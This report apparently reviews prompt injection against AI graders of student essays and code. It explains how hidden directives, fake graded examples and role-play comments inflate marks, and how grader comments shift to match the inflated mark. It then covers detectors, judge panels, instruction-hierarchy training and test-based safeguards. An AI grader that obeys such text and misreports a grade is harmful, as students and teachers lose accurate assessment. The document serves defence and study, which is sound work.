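PIGuard is a small open model trained to recognise prompt injection. In the Michigan set-up, it screens each answer before grading, and the system rejects any answer it flags. PIGuard caught 94% of the handwritten directives, 88% of the refined ones and 78% of the fake examples.

The rates behind these averages varied widely by subject. PIGuard caught every handwritten directive in three of the four subjects, but only about 75% in essays. It caught only about half of the fake examples in earth science answers.

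With PIGuard in place, fake examples still raised 15% to 23% of grades, even under the favourable assumption that attacks could be removed perfectly from flagged answers. Li and colleagues gave each flagged answer the grade it had received without the attack. They had that grade because they had added the attacks themselves, but a school has only the attacked version.

The paper reports a 22% success rate for handwritten directives against Gemini 3 Flash, which is hard to explain. PIGuard missed only about 6% of these attacks, and a flagged answer can't count as a grade increase if it gets its clean grade back.

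### How many flags are false alarms?

The false-alarm rate is the share of honest submissions that a guard model flags. The paper doesn't give this rate for handwritten directives, but we can calculate it from PIGuard's recall and precision, because half the answers in the test contained an attack. PIGuard flagged 93.9% of the attacked answers (its recall), and 99.6% of the answers it flagged contained an attack (its precision).

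Given 1,000 attacked answers and 1,000 honest ones, PIGuard would flag 939 of the attacked answers. If those make up 99.6% of all flags, the total is 939 / 0.996, or about 943. The other four flags are on honest answers, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.4%.

In a real course, far fewer than half the submissions are likely to contain an attack. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 do, about the share of résumés with hidden text in the hireEZ count. PIGuard would flag about 9 of the 10 attacked submissions and about 4 of the 990 honest ones. Around 30% of the flagged students would be innocent, despite the test's 99.6% precision. If only one submission in 1,000 contained an attack, about four out of five flags would be false.

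The 0.4% is also an average, and the rate ranged from zero to about 1.4% across subjects and graders. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on text that contained no attacks and found that the rate can be much higher for other kinds of text. The table applies PIGuard's false-alarm rates from both studies to the same 1,000 submissions, assuming it still catches 94% of attacks.

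| Text used to measure false alarms | False-alarm rate | Honest submissions flagged, out of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student answers, average | 0.4% | 4 | About 70% |
| Student answers, highest rate | 1.4% | 14 | 40% |
| Software README files, formatting code removed | 5.6% | 55 | 15% |
| Mixed README files, emails and web pages | 9.4% | 93 | 9% |
| Software README files, unchanged | 24.6% | 244 | 4% |

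README files explain how to use software, and students may submit similar files with programming projects. Liu didn't test student work, so the lower rows are only a warning about what could happen in grading.

The share of attacks a detector catches varies just as much. Liu adjusted PIGuard's threshold on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless text. It then caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, which had supplied some of its training data, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Liu recommends testing detectors on the kind of text they will screen and reporting how many attacks they catch at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. A school could start by running a detector on old submissions that staff have checked and counting how many honest ones it flags.

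### What should happen after a flag?

Students often write to the person marking their work for good reasons. They might write "Please mark the second version, the first is a draft" or "To the marker: my answer continues on page 4". A student on a security course might quote an injection to explain it.

Detectors can mistake harmless text for an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that such defences often respond to particular words, topics or positions in the text instead of harmful intent. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard model called Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other guard models flagged none of these prompts.

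A flag should therefore prompt a person to review the submission, not trigger an automatic zero or an accusation. The reviewer needs to see the original file and, if the detector can show it, the passage that caused the flag. They then decide separately what mark the work deserves without that passage and whether the student was trying to manipulate the grader. Before any penalty, the student should see the evidence and have a chance to respond, since hidden text can come from a downloaded template.

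Another option is to delete the suspicious passage and grade the rest automatically. Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SteadyEval* on 428 answers from machine-learning and computer-networking exams, marked from 1 to 10. They trained a filter to remove injected text, then passed the cleaned answers to an unchanged grader, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Without the filter, directives raised marks by an average of 1.2 points. With it, the average change was close to zero, but 27% to 36% of marks still rose by at least two points, depending on the directive. Many other marks must have fallen to cancel out those rises.

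The filter also raised the marks of honest answers, by an average of 1.84 points in machine learning and 0.62 in networking. The average error relative to human marks fell from 2.81 to 2.25 points in machine learning but rose from 2.59 to 3.27 in networking. So cleaning an answer doesn't reliably restore its clean grade, although the PIGuard results are based on the assumption that it does.

Anghel and colleagues suggest that the filter sometimes removed protocol names and other short terms that earn partial credit in networking. They also warn that it could disadvantage non-native speakers and students who write informally, if their explanations sound like instructions. They recommend regularly checking what the filter removes and having people review borderline cases.

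### Checking the grader's explanation

A guard model can also screen what the grader writes. The Michigan team added an output guard to catch explanations that mention an "updated instruction". PIGuard screened only the input, so its results don't show how well an output guard works.

A guard that screens the grader's output has little to check when the grader returns only numbers, as in the code studies by Sahoo and colleagues. Written comments may not reveal the manipulation either, because they can change to match the inflated mark, as Copilot's did in the Hong Kong study.

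Graders rarely report a directive even when they resist it. Wanjura and colleagues found that the three leading model families mentioned the directive in only 1.4% of trials. GPT-4o mini, the model the directives influenced most, never did. A normal-looking explanation from a grader is therefore poor evidence that a submission contains no directive.

### Several graders instead of one

A panel of graders can take the median of its members' marks, so one inflated mark has little effect. This works well only if most members usually resist the attack. If a directive fools each of five graders 10% of the time, independently of the others, it will fool a majority less than 1% of the time. At 60%, it will fool a majority 68% of the time, and the panel will do worse than a single grader. If a directive always fools either all five graders or none, the panel is no safer than one grader.

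In April 2025, Maloyan and Namiot tested panels of AI judges that combined verdicts by majority vote and scores by median. A plain order to give a high score succeeded 49% of the time on average against their five individual judges, 18.7% against panels of five different models, and 12.4% against panels of seven. Their strongest attack, refined by automatic search, succeeded 26.8% of the time against panels of five and 19.3% against panels of seven. Panels of different models resisted attacks better than panels of similar ones.

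The improvement is larger than voting alone would normally produce. If the five named judges formed the panel and made independent mistakes, a plain order would fool at least three of them about 49% of the time. Using the median may explain part of the gap, because three scores can each move by more than two points, the change that counted as a success, while the median moves by less. But the paper names only five judges and reports results for panels of seven, so it isn't clear which models were on the panels.

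Different models can also share a weakness. Attacks that fooled one open model fooled another 50% to 63% of the time. In the January 2026 code study, the same role-play strategy raised most of the grades given by seven of nine models, which came from five companies. A panel of those seven would probably have given little protection against it.

Another option is to have the model compare two pieces of work instead of giving each a mark. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that a five-token phrase could greatly raise individual scores, while comparisons were harder to manipulate. Maloyan and Namiot also recommend comparisons, but their results add little support. They reason that their attacks changed verdicts less often than they succeeded overall, but every changed verdict counted as a success, so changed verdicts could never outnumber successes.

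Comparisons also produce a ranking rather than marks, so to decide who passes, a school would need to compare each submission with examples that people have already marked, including some close to the pass mark.

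## Can a grader be trained to treat submitted work as evidence?

Researchers have trained several models to ignore most instructions hidden in text marked as untrusted, but few of their tests involve grading. One leading defence almost completely blocks unrelated instructions but does little against instructions about the user's own task, and a request for a higher mark is one of those.

### Whose instruction wins?

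An instruction hierarchy ranks the messages in a prompt by authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a March 2026 paper from OpenAI, use this order:

system > developer > user > tool

The system message comes from the company that provides the model, the developer message from whoever builds the application, and the user message from the person using it. A tool message contains material the software fetches, such as a web page. Many models have no separate developer message, so the application's builder writes the system message instead.

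To apply the hierarchy, start with every possible reply and work down the ranking. At each level, keep only the replies that satisfy that level's instructions. If none would be left, ignore that level:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if this leaves at least one reply; otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)

Here C_i is the set of replies that level i allows, and B_(i−1) is the set still available after the levels above it.

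This rule protects a grader only if the teacher's instructions limit the mark. If the teacher asks only for five whole numbers in the right ranges, a student's request for full marks is compatible with the instructions, and the rule allows it. If the teacher asks for the marks that the rubric supports, the vowel-counting function can get at most 40, so the rule rejects a request for 100. But if an essay could fairly receive either 14 or 16, the rule would still let its writer choose 16. A grader needs a stricter rule, under which it never follows a submission's requests about the mark.

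A submission in the user message has the user's authority, so the hierarchy can't distinguish it from a rubric in the same message. Guo and colleagues used a second model to check replies and told it that when two instructions of equal authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. Under that rule, a grader would be right to obey a directive at the end of an essay that comes after the rubric, as in the Estonian template.

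A developer can avoid this by putting the rubric in the developer message and passing the submission to the model as a tool result. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues tested commercial models in a similar way, using a dummy tool that returned the untrusted text.

### Training against an attacker

*IH-Challenge* is a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting lower-priority message, and a short Python program that scores the reply. For example, the instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" in every reply. The program only checks for that word, so no message in the slot can change what counts as a correct reply.

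A language model writes the tasks, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers keep only the tasks whose scoring program correctly separates the two kinds of reply, then review those tasks by hand. They keep the tasks easy so that a failure reflects following the wrong instruction rather than a lack of skill. Some tasks combine up to six rules. Others ask the model to find information in a message and report it in a fixed format, and these are the tasks most similar to grading. Another group contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that isn't confidential, and the model fails these if it refuses.

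During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the message that fills the slot. It tests whether each draft fools the model being trained and revises the message until it ends the process or runs out of attempts. The final version becomes the training case, so the cases get harder as the model being trained improves.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model, in this way.

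| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of robustness | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden, handled correctly | 79% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat replies that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
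| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model didn't become more prone to refusing harmless requests, but its chat replies got slightly worse. When the researchers left harmless requests that look forbidden out of the training data, average robustness rose a little further, to 95.7%, but the score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A grader trained only on attacks might similarly learn to distrust honest work.

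The training didn't make the model secure against every attacker. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

None of the named tests involves grading. GPT-5 Mini was easy to steer in the Michigan State study, so an obvious next step would be to repeat that study with the trained version.

### A separate place for untrusted text

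*Meta-SecAlign* adds a role called "input" to the chat format. The user message contains the task, and the input message contains the untrusted text. The software that assembles the prompt prevents text in the input message from closing that message and opening a new one. Training teaches the model not to follow any instructions in the input, even those that don't conflict with the user's.

In one training example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish. The input reads "Omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good reply gives the recipe, and the bad reply answers the yoga question. The undefended model writes both replies in advance. It writes the good one from a prompt without the yoga question, and the bad one from the yoga question alone.

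Chen and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ(β × (G − B))

G = log [p(good reply) / p₀(good reply)]

B = log [p(bad reply) / p₀(bad reply)]

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and p₀ is the probability the undefended model assigns to it. Both models receive the prompt with the injected question. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point.

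At the start, p equals p₀, so G and B are both 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one. For example, if β is 0.1 and G exceeds B by 20, the loss is about 0.13.

In an earlier version of the method, the injected text always came at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in the prompt even when it came from the user. Llama-3.3-70B trained this way completed 15.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. When the researchers put about half the injections at the start, it completed 84.5%.

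Besides the large improvement on SEP described earlier, the share of attacks on Llama-3.3-70B that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark. None of the model's scores on eight tests of usefulness fell by more than 2.7 percentage points.

In a smaller experiment that is closer to what a grader has to do, Chen and colleagues asked the model to rephrase commands without following them. The undefended model did this correctly 19.8% of the time, and the trained model 78.9%. The training therefore made the model better at treating an instruction as text to work on.

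The method works only if the software can identify which text is untrusted. That is easy in grading, because the submission arrives as a separate file or form field.

### When the directive is about the same task

A question about yoga is irrelevant to a recipe, so a model can learn to ignore it. A demand for full marks is harder to dismiss as irrelevant because it concerns what the teacher asked the model to decide.

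*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up to *Meta-SecAlign*, examined 481 attacks that were close to the user's task. In one, the user asked for a patient's diagnosis, and the injected text asked for a plausible but wrong one. These attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026, and 55.1% of the time after *Meta-SecAlign* training. *SecPO*'s method reduced the rate to 12.3%.

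The new method makes two changes. First, it uses stronger attacks during training. An attacking model proposes eight versions of each injected instruction, keeps the best, and repeats this for 30 rounds, for a total of 240 attempts per example.

The second change is to the loss. In *Meta-SecAlign*, p₀ comes from the undefended model's response to the attacked prompt, so the loss partly holds the new model to the old one's insecure behaviour. In *SecPO*, p₀ comes from the same undefended model's response to the prompt without the attack. The ideal model would satisfy this equation for every reply:

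p(reply | attacked prompt) = p₀(reply | clean prompt)

In a grader, this would make the attacked grade equal to the undefended model's clean grade, apart from random variation.

*SecPO* also tested a search that could try up to 800 versions of an attack on each request. The search succeeded on 93.7% of requests against *Meta-SecAlign* and 13.3% against the new model. Average usefulness over six benchmarks hardly changed, going from 88.9% for the undefended model to 89.1% after training. A student who hands in one essay gets far fewer attempts, so neither attack success rate predicts how often a classroom attack would work.

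In another October paper, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) train models more directly to treat instructions as text to be processed. They pair two text-processing instructions that each apply to the other. In their example, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply is the user's message, unchanged, inside tags. A grader similarly has to apply the rubric to the submission, regardless of any instructions the submission contains.

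The researchers found no conflicts of this kind in *IH-Challenge* or in a similar training set from NVIDIA. They made 9,544 and trained two small models on them. To measure the effect, they divided each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. This ratio rose by an average of 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Average scores without conflicts changed by less than two points. The tests covered translation, rule-following and tool use, but did not include attacks adapted to the trained models.

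### Changing the tag or the signal

In 2024, Yamamura and Ganguli tested an early defense in essay grading. They made their own attack strings less effective by changing Llama's role tag, replacing the word "user" with a new token that never occurs in ordinary text. To isolate the effect, they trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B twice on about two million conversations, changing only the tag between runs.

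They tested only three strings, all of which they had optimised against a model with the old tag, so a new search might find others that work. The repair also doesn't address ordinary directives.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal signals as it processes each prompt, without changing its weights. They look for attention heads through which the lower-priority instruction affects the first token of the reply more than the higher-priority one does. In those heads, they multiply the signal from the higher-priority instruction by 3.5 and the signal from the other by 0.25. In simple conflicts between instructions, three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system message less than 18% of the time before the adjustment and 70% to 92% of the time after it.

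This would be awkward to use in a grader. The standard version has to locate the conflicting instruction first, and a school that could locate it could show it to a teacher instead. A simpler version reduces the model's attention to the entire user message, which could include the student's work. That version lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 8.5 points, although a gentler setting lowered it by only 1.9. The method may also choose attention heads poorly when the grader replies in JSON, because the first token is then usually a bracket, whatever the mark.

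*How Language Models Choose Sides* has narrower evidence for the same idea. In this 2026 study, editing Llama-3.1-8B's internal state raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, but only on four conflicts about format and style.

### Where models still break the hierarchy

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), first released in July, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. When a user contradicted the system message, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time on average. They resisted instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time. The last two columns below split the scores for tool results by whether the system message warned the model about instructions in tool output.

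| Model | System over user | User over tool, overall | User over tool, no warning | User over tool, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mean of 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

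Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite did about equally badly without a warning, but the warning helped only Grok. Grok's results also show that a model can reliably prioritize the system message over the user and still follow instructions in a document.

Results also varied with the kind of instruction. With tool results, the models were best at protecting confidential information (80.3%) and worst at keeping to the required format (49.8%). When the injected instruction was to misreport what the tool had returned, they resisted only 45.4% of the time. This is the benchmark's closest parallel to a false grade, since in both cases the attacker wants the model to misreport material it has just processed.

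The two tracks use different tasks, so the averages don't show that a submission is safer in a user message than in a tool message. *IH-Benchmark* also has no grading task. A school would have to test both arrangements with its own rubric.

Even models trained to rank messages by role can fail as graders. *Position, Role or Label* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to prioritize system, developer and user messages, in that order. In the code studies by Sahoo and colleagues, role-play attacks still succeeded on nearly every submission with gpt-oss-20b and on about a third with gpt-oss-120b.

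### The proposal for "adjudicative robustness"

In their January 2026 paper, Sahoo and colleagues argue that general RLHF can't produce a trustworthy grader. They call for "Adjudicative Robustness", which means field-specific training that teaches models to put evidence above compliance with instructions. They also call this goal "Pedagogical Alignment". They didn't build or test such a grader, and they don't specify what data or reward would produce one.

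Training a grader to put evidence above every instruction is too broad a goal, because a rubric is also an instruction. Such a grader might award marks for an elegant method that the teacher had decided not to reward. The grader should follow the teacher's instructions about how to use the evidence and ignore any instructions in the submission about the mark.

It is also unclear whether the training has to be specific to grading, as Sahoo and colleagues assume. *Meta-SecAlign* failed on attacks close to the user's task, which seems to support their assumption. But *SecPO* reduced the success rate of those attacks to 12.3% with general-purpose training examples, so stronger attacks in training and a better loss function may matter more than the subject of the examples. Comparing general and grading-specific training on the same set of submissions would test this.

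### A training set for graders

To teach a grader to treat submissions as evidence, researchers could give it several versions of the same work, each with a known target.

| Version of the submission | Target mark |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The mark set by tests or human markers |
| With a directive or fake graded examples | Same as unchanged |
| With a harmless comment of similar length | Same as unchanged |
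| With a false claim that the program passes its tests | Same as unchanged |
| With an honest comment that explains a sound method | Higher, if the rubric gives credit for it |
| With a note about which of two drafts to mark | The mark for that draft, if the teacher allows such notes |

For the pair with and without a directive, a simple reward would be:

reward = −|c − m| − λ × |a − c|

As before, c and a are the clean and attacked grades. The correct mark is m, and λ sets how much weight the reward puts on keeping the two grades equal, compared with grading accurately. Suppose the function that returns nothing deserves 20, and λ is 1. A grader that gives the function 20 without the directive and 100 with the directive gets a reward of −80. A grader that gives 50 both times gets −30, and one that gives 20 both times gets 0, the best possible reward.

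Both terms are necessary. If the reward covered only equal grades, a grader could get a perfect score by giving every submission 50. Using *SecPO* directly would make the undefended model's own clean grade the target, so the grader would learn that model's mistakes and keep passing any broken program the undefended model had passed. The second term penalises lowered grades as well as raised ones, so the grader wouldn't learn to mark down a security student who quotes an injection.

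The honest comments have the same purpose as the harmless requests in *IH-Challenge*. Without them, a grader could do well in training by ignoring all comments, and a student who explained a good method in a comment would lose partial credit. Directives should also appear at the start, middle and end of submissions, so that the grader doesn't learn to skip the last few lines.

As in *IH-Challenge*, an attacking model could write new instructions to the grader during training. This method suits code because adding a comment doesn't change which tests a program passes. Researchers would only have to stop the attacker from adding comments that earn marks by accurately explaining the code. Essays are harder because an added sentence may change the mark the essay deserves. Researchers would have to restrict the attacker to sentences about the grade, or have people mark the altered essays again.

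Parts of this training already exist. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned graders on human marks, which taught them to grade accurately, but the training examples weren't designed around instructions hidden in the work. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes "master keys", superficial inputs that make AI judges accept answers without real reasoning, and mentions a proposal for training judges specifically to resist them.

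Researchers would need to test a grader trained on the full set with questions and kinds of attack that were absent from its training, and with an attacker that can adapt to the finished grader. They should report both false passes and the partial credit that honest students lose, since a grader could reduce false passes by withholding more partial credit.

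## What can tests and human checks outside the model catch?

Running submitted code against tests can stop a directive from getting most broken programs a passing mark, provided that software turns the test results into marks without involving the model. Essays have no equivalent test, so they depend on human checks, and there is little evidence on how often people catch directives.

As much of the grade as possible should come from evidence that text in the submission can't change. A test gives the same result whatever a comment says, while warnings and extra training only make a model less likely to follow instructions in the comment.

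### Letting tests set the correctness marks

The rubric used by Sahoo and colleagues gives 60 marks for correctness and 40 for format, speed and memory use. Suppose six tests, worth 10 marks each, determine the correctness marks, and a model awards the other 40. The function that returns nothing fails every test. Even if the model follows a hidden instruction and awards all 40 of its marks, the total is below the pass mark of 50.

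No directive in the January 2026 study should have been able to change those 60 marks, because each attacked program had to give the same output as before. If a directive broke the program, the student would lose marks.

But this protection ends once a program passes a single test. Suppose the student changes the function to return 0 for every word. It is still useless, but it passes a test that uses "sky", which has no vowels. That earns 10 marks, and the model's 40 bring the total to 50. The general rule is:

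share of tests needed = (pass mark − marks the model controls) / marks the tests control

To get a passing grade here, a program must pass at least (50 − 40) / 60 of the tests, or one in six. If the pass mark were 40, it could fail every test and still get a passing grade.

A minimum correctness score would close most of this gap. In the last column below, a program also needs at least 30 of the 60 correctness marks to pass.

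| Tests passed | Marks from tests | Marks needed from the model | Can a directive secure a pass? | With a minimum of 30 for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0 | 50, but only 40 exist | No | No |
| 1 of 6 | 10 | 40 | Yes | No |
| 2 of 6 | 20 | 30 | Yes | No |
| 3 of 6 | 30 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 of 6 | 40 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 or 6 of 6 | 50 or 60 | 0 | Passes anyway | Passes anyway |

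With the minimum in place, a directive can affect the result only for programs that pass three or four tests. Those that pass three need just 20 of the model's 40 marks, and those that pass four need just 10. Many would earn these marks without a directive. The minimum also keeps a tidy but useless program from passing when nobody is cheating.

A school could further reduce the model's share of the grading by using software to measure running time and memory use. It should award marks for these only to programs that pass enough tests, since a function that does nothing runs very fast.

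### Graders that combine tests with a model

This safeguard fails if the model sets the total mark. If a grader sends the model the code and the test results and asks for a mark out of 100, an instruction hidden in the code could lead the model to ignore the results.

Several systems leave the grading decision to the model. In *ITAS* (2026), a tutoring system, the model receives the student's code and its outputs and decides whether the work passes. The grader built by Hajizada and colleagues shows the model the outputs saved in the student's notebook, a file that stores code and results together. It uses those outputs as submitted, so a student could alter a saved result without fixing the code. The grader would have to rerun the notebook to get evidence that the student can't edit.

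Adding tests to a system doesn't guarantee accurate marks either. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with unit tests, which check small parts of a program. On 79 submissions, the system's scores had a correlation of −0.18 with human scores, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its average score was about 60, compared with about 81 for the human graders. Two graders can produce similar score distributions while disagreeing about which students did well, so the similar shapes of the two distributions don't establish that the system and the humans ranked the work similarly, as Qiu and colleagues suggest they did.

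*Autograder+* (2025) runs student code in an isolated sandbox and uses a model to write feedback. Its evaluation compared that feedback with teaching assistants' comments on 600 submissions. None of these results show how many failing programs would receive a passing grade if tests set the correctness marks and a hidden instruction targeted the remaining marks.

Asking a model to write tests is a poor substitute for running them. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python programs. Adding a comment that declared the code correct lowered the share of incorrect programs the model recognised by 11.7 percentage points. When the model had to write test cases before giving its verdict, the comment still lowered that share by 6.7 points. Writing test cases also reduced the share of correct programs the model recognised, from 79.7% to 63.8% on programs without the comment.

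### When the tests and the model disagree

Sahoo and colleagues propose comparing the model's grade with a simple outside check, such as unit tests, and flagging any submission where the two differ by more than a safety threshold. They didn't evaluate the rule or suggest a value for the threshold.

A school could ask the model for correctness marks that don't count towards the grade, and have a teacher look at any program to which the model gives, say, at least 20 more marks than the tests do. If a directive leads the model to give 60 to a function that returns nothing, and the tests give it 0, the teacher sees the program and the directive earns it no correctness marks.

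Honest students will also trigger the rule. If a student writes a good function but calls it `count_vowel` instead of `count_vowels`, the tests can't find it and it scores zero, while the model may rightly give it nearly full marks. A person should therefore check each flagged submission to find out whether the model or the tests graded it wrongly.

The number of false alarms depends on how well the model recognises broken code. In Moon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o accepted about 37% of incorrect Python programs that contained no misleading comment, so a rule based on its verdicts would flag more than a third of failing work. The newer models that Farrag tested in November 2026 accepted 1.0% of buggy programs. The two studies used different programs, but the rule looks far more practical with the newer models.

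This check would still miss gaps below the threshold, as well as hidden instructions that raise only the format or efficiency marks. It also can't flag a broken program that passes because the tests are too weak.

### Removing comments and changing names

Another option is to give the model a cleaned copy of the code and run the tests on the original. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, built a suitable cleaner for a study of whether models recognise their own code. It removes comments and docstrings, replaces the names of local variables and parameters with labels such as `v_0`, and standardises the layout. Cleaning did not change the share of programs that passed their tests.

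They didn't test it against embedded directives, but its rules show what it would remove.

| Where the directive is | After cleaning | What an honest student may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and docstrings | Removed | Credit for documentation or for explaining a sound method |
| Names of local variables and parameters | Replaced | Credit for clear naming |
| Names of main functions and classes | Still there, because the tests use them | Nothing |
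| Text strings, including those in code that never runs | Still there | Nothing |

The role-play directives in the January study were in comments, so this cleaner would have removed the most effective attack. That doesn't prove the cleaner would stop role play in general, because nobody has measured how well the same wording works in a text string. A cleaner can't delete every string, because many programs need strings to produce the right output.

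A cleaner that replaces variable names could itself cause undeserved passes. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings, models accepted more broken code. The share of incorrect Python programs they recognised fell from 63.1% to 55.4% with GPT-4o and from 80.7% to 69.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the model stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient.

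Names also help a model work out what code is for. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from its original code. When the names were obscured, it just described the code line by line. Shen, Xi and colleagues found in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) that models generally understood code less well when placeholders replaced its names. Misleading names biased the models' answers towards what the names suggested. Those tests used older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

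For most courses, it seems worth removing comments but not replacing names. Sahoo and colleagues found that directives in names were less effective against larger models, so replacing names would do little to prevent manipulation and could make grading less accurate.

If documentation earns marks, the school can grade it in a separate request. One request would show the model the original code and ask only for the 10 format marks, and another would show it the cleaned copy and ask for the remaining marks. A directive in a comment could then raise the grade by at most 10 marks. A person would still need to read explanations that deserve partial credit for correctness.

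Cleaners can have bugs too. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's cleaner missed some names, and a later version broke imports inside functions. A school should check that cleaned programs pass the same tests as the originals.

### How students cheat the tests

Students were manipulating automatic graders before language models were used for grading. In *Smart Like a Fox* (2019), Kratzke studied two first-semester Java courses with 192 students, whose work was graded by the Virtual Programming Lab, a test-based grader for the course platform Moodle. Kratzke examined 570 of the 3,344 submissions by hand, mostly ones with suspicious features such as an unusual number of attempts, and found four kinds of trick.

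| Trick | Cases | What the program does | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 66 | Stores the answers to known test cases instead of solving the problem | Randomised tests |
| Evasion | 31 | Gets the right answer without the required technique | Software that checks the code's structure |
| Redirection | 6 | Calls the teacher's own reference solution | Separate processes for the submission and the grader |
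| Injection | 2 | Prints text that the grading software mistakes for its own result | Separate output channels |

Kratzke warns against using these counts to estimate how common each trick is. The counts do show that beginners find such tricks, and that students can control test results unless the school builds the grader carefully.

The injection trick closely resembles an instruction embedded in a student's work, because in both cases the grader wrongly treats the student's text as something that can determine the mark. But the injection trick has a much stronger remedy, because an operating system can keep two processes apart whatever the student writes, while a boundary in a prompt can't guarantee that separation.

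Overfitting is the greater danger when a model controls 40 marks, because a program with one stored answer could pass the single test it needs. Randomised tests make this harder, and with a minimum correctness score, one lucky pass counts for much less. The disagreement rule can also work in reverse, flagging programs that pass the tests but that the model marks as wrong, because a model that reads the code may detect a list of stored answers that the tests can't.

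Tests can also misgrade honest work. Challen and Nordick (2026), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, note that teachers who list test cases by hand often produce graders that misclassify submissions. Their system, Questioner, generates a grader from a correct solution instead of a handwritten list of cases, then checks the grader's accuracy. In four years they used it to write nearly 800 questions for a large introductory course.

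Even accurate tests measure only what a program does. One small mistake can make every test fail, although the student understood most of the problem. A program can also give the right answer when its method is wrong. *ITAS* requires both a correct output and a suitable approach because quantum programs that reflect different levels of understanding can produce identical measurements. Judging approach and understanding requires a person or a model, so a school can't grade the whole rubric with tests alone.

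### Which essays should people check?

With essays, the outside evidence has to come from a person, and staff can limit the work by reading a random sample. If they read 10% of submissions, they have a 10% chance of reading any given essay that contains a hidden directive. If ten students cheat, staff have a 65% chance of reading at least one of their essays, but will probably miss most of them. Sampling is better for estimating how common the problem is. If staff read 300 random essays and find no directives, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the essays contain one, assuming they notice every directive they read.

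Staff should have a second marker check a sample of high marks, especially those far above a student's earlier work, as well as marks near the pass line. Many schools would look first near the pass line, where a small error changes the result. A second marker there would catch an essay that a hidden instruction had moved from 45 to 55. But hidden instructions often ask for full marks, and checking only near the pass line would miss an essay raised from 30 to 95.

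Sending uncertain cases to a person can also miss essays with hidden instructions. Hajizada and colleagues describe SURE, which uses the consistency of a model's answers to select work for human review. If a grader obeys a hidden instruction every time, it keeps giving the same inflated mark, so the essay looks like a clear case.

### A person as the second marker

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* proposes replacing one of Estonia's two human markers with a model and having a human moderator settle large differences. Karjus and colleagues expect human involvement to catch most injections but didn't test this.

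The ninth-grade trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the gap between the human and AI marks would reveal the attack. Estonia's 30% limit for calling in a third marker would be 8.1 points on the trial's 27-point scale. GPT-4.1 already scored the essays 1.7 points above the human average, and the added sentence raised its scores by another 6.4. The average gap would be about 8.1 points, right at the limit, so many attacked essays would fall below it. For those essays, averaging the two scores would still halve the gain from the added sentence to about 3.2 points.

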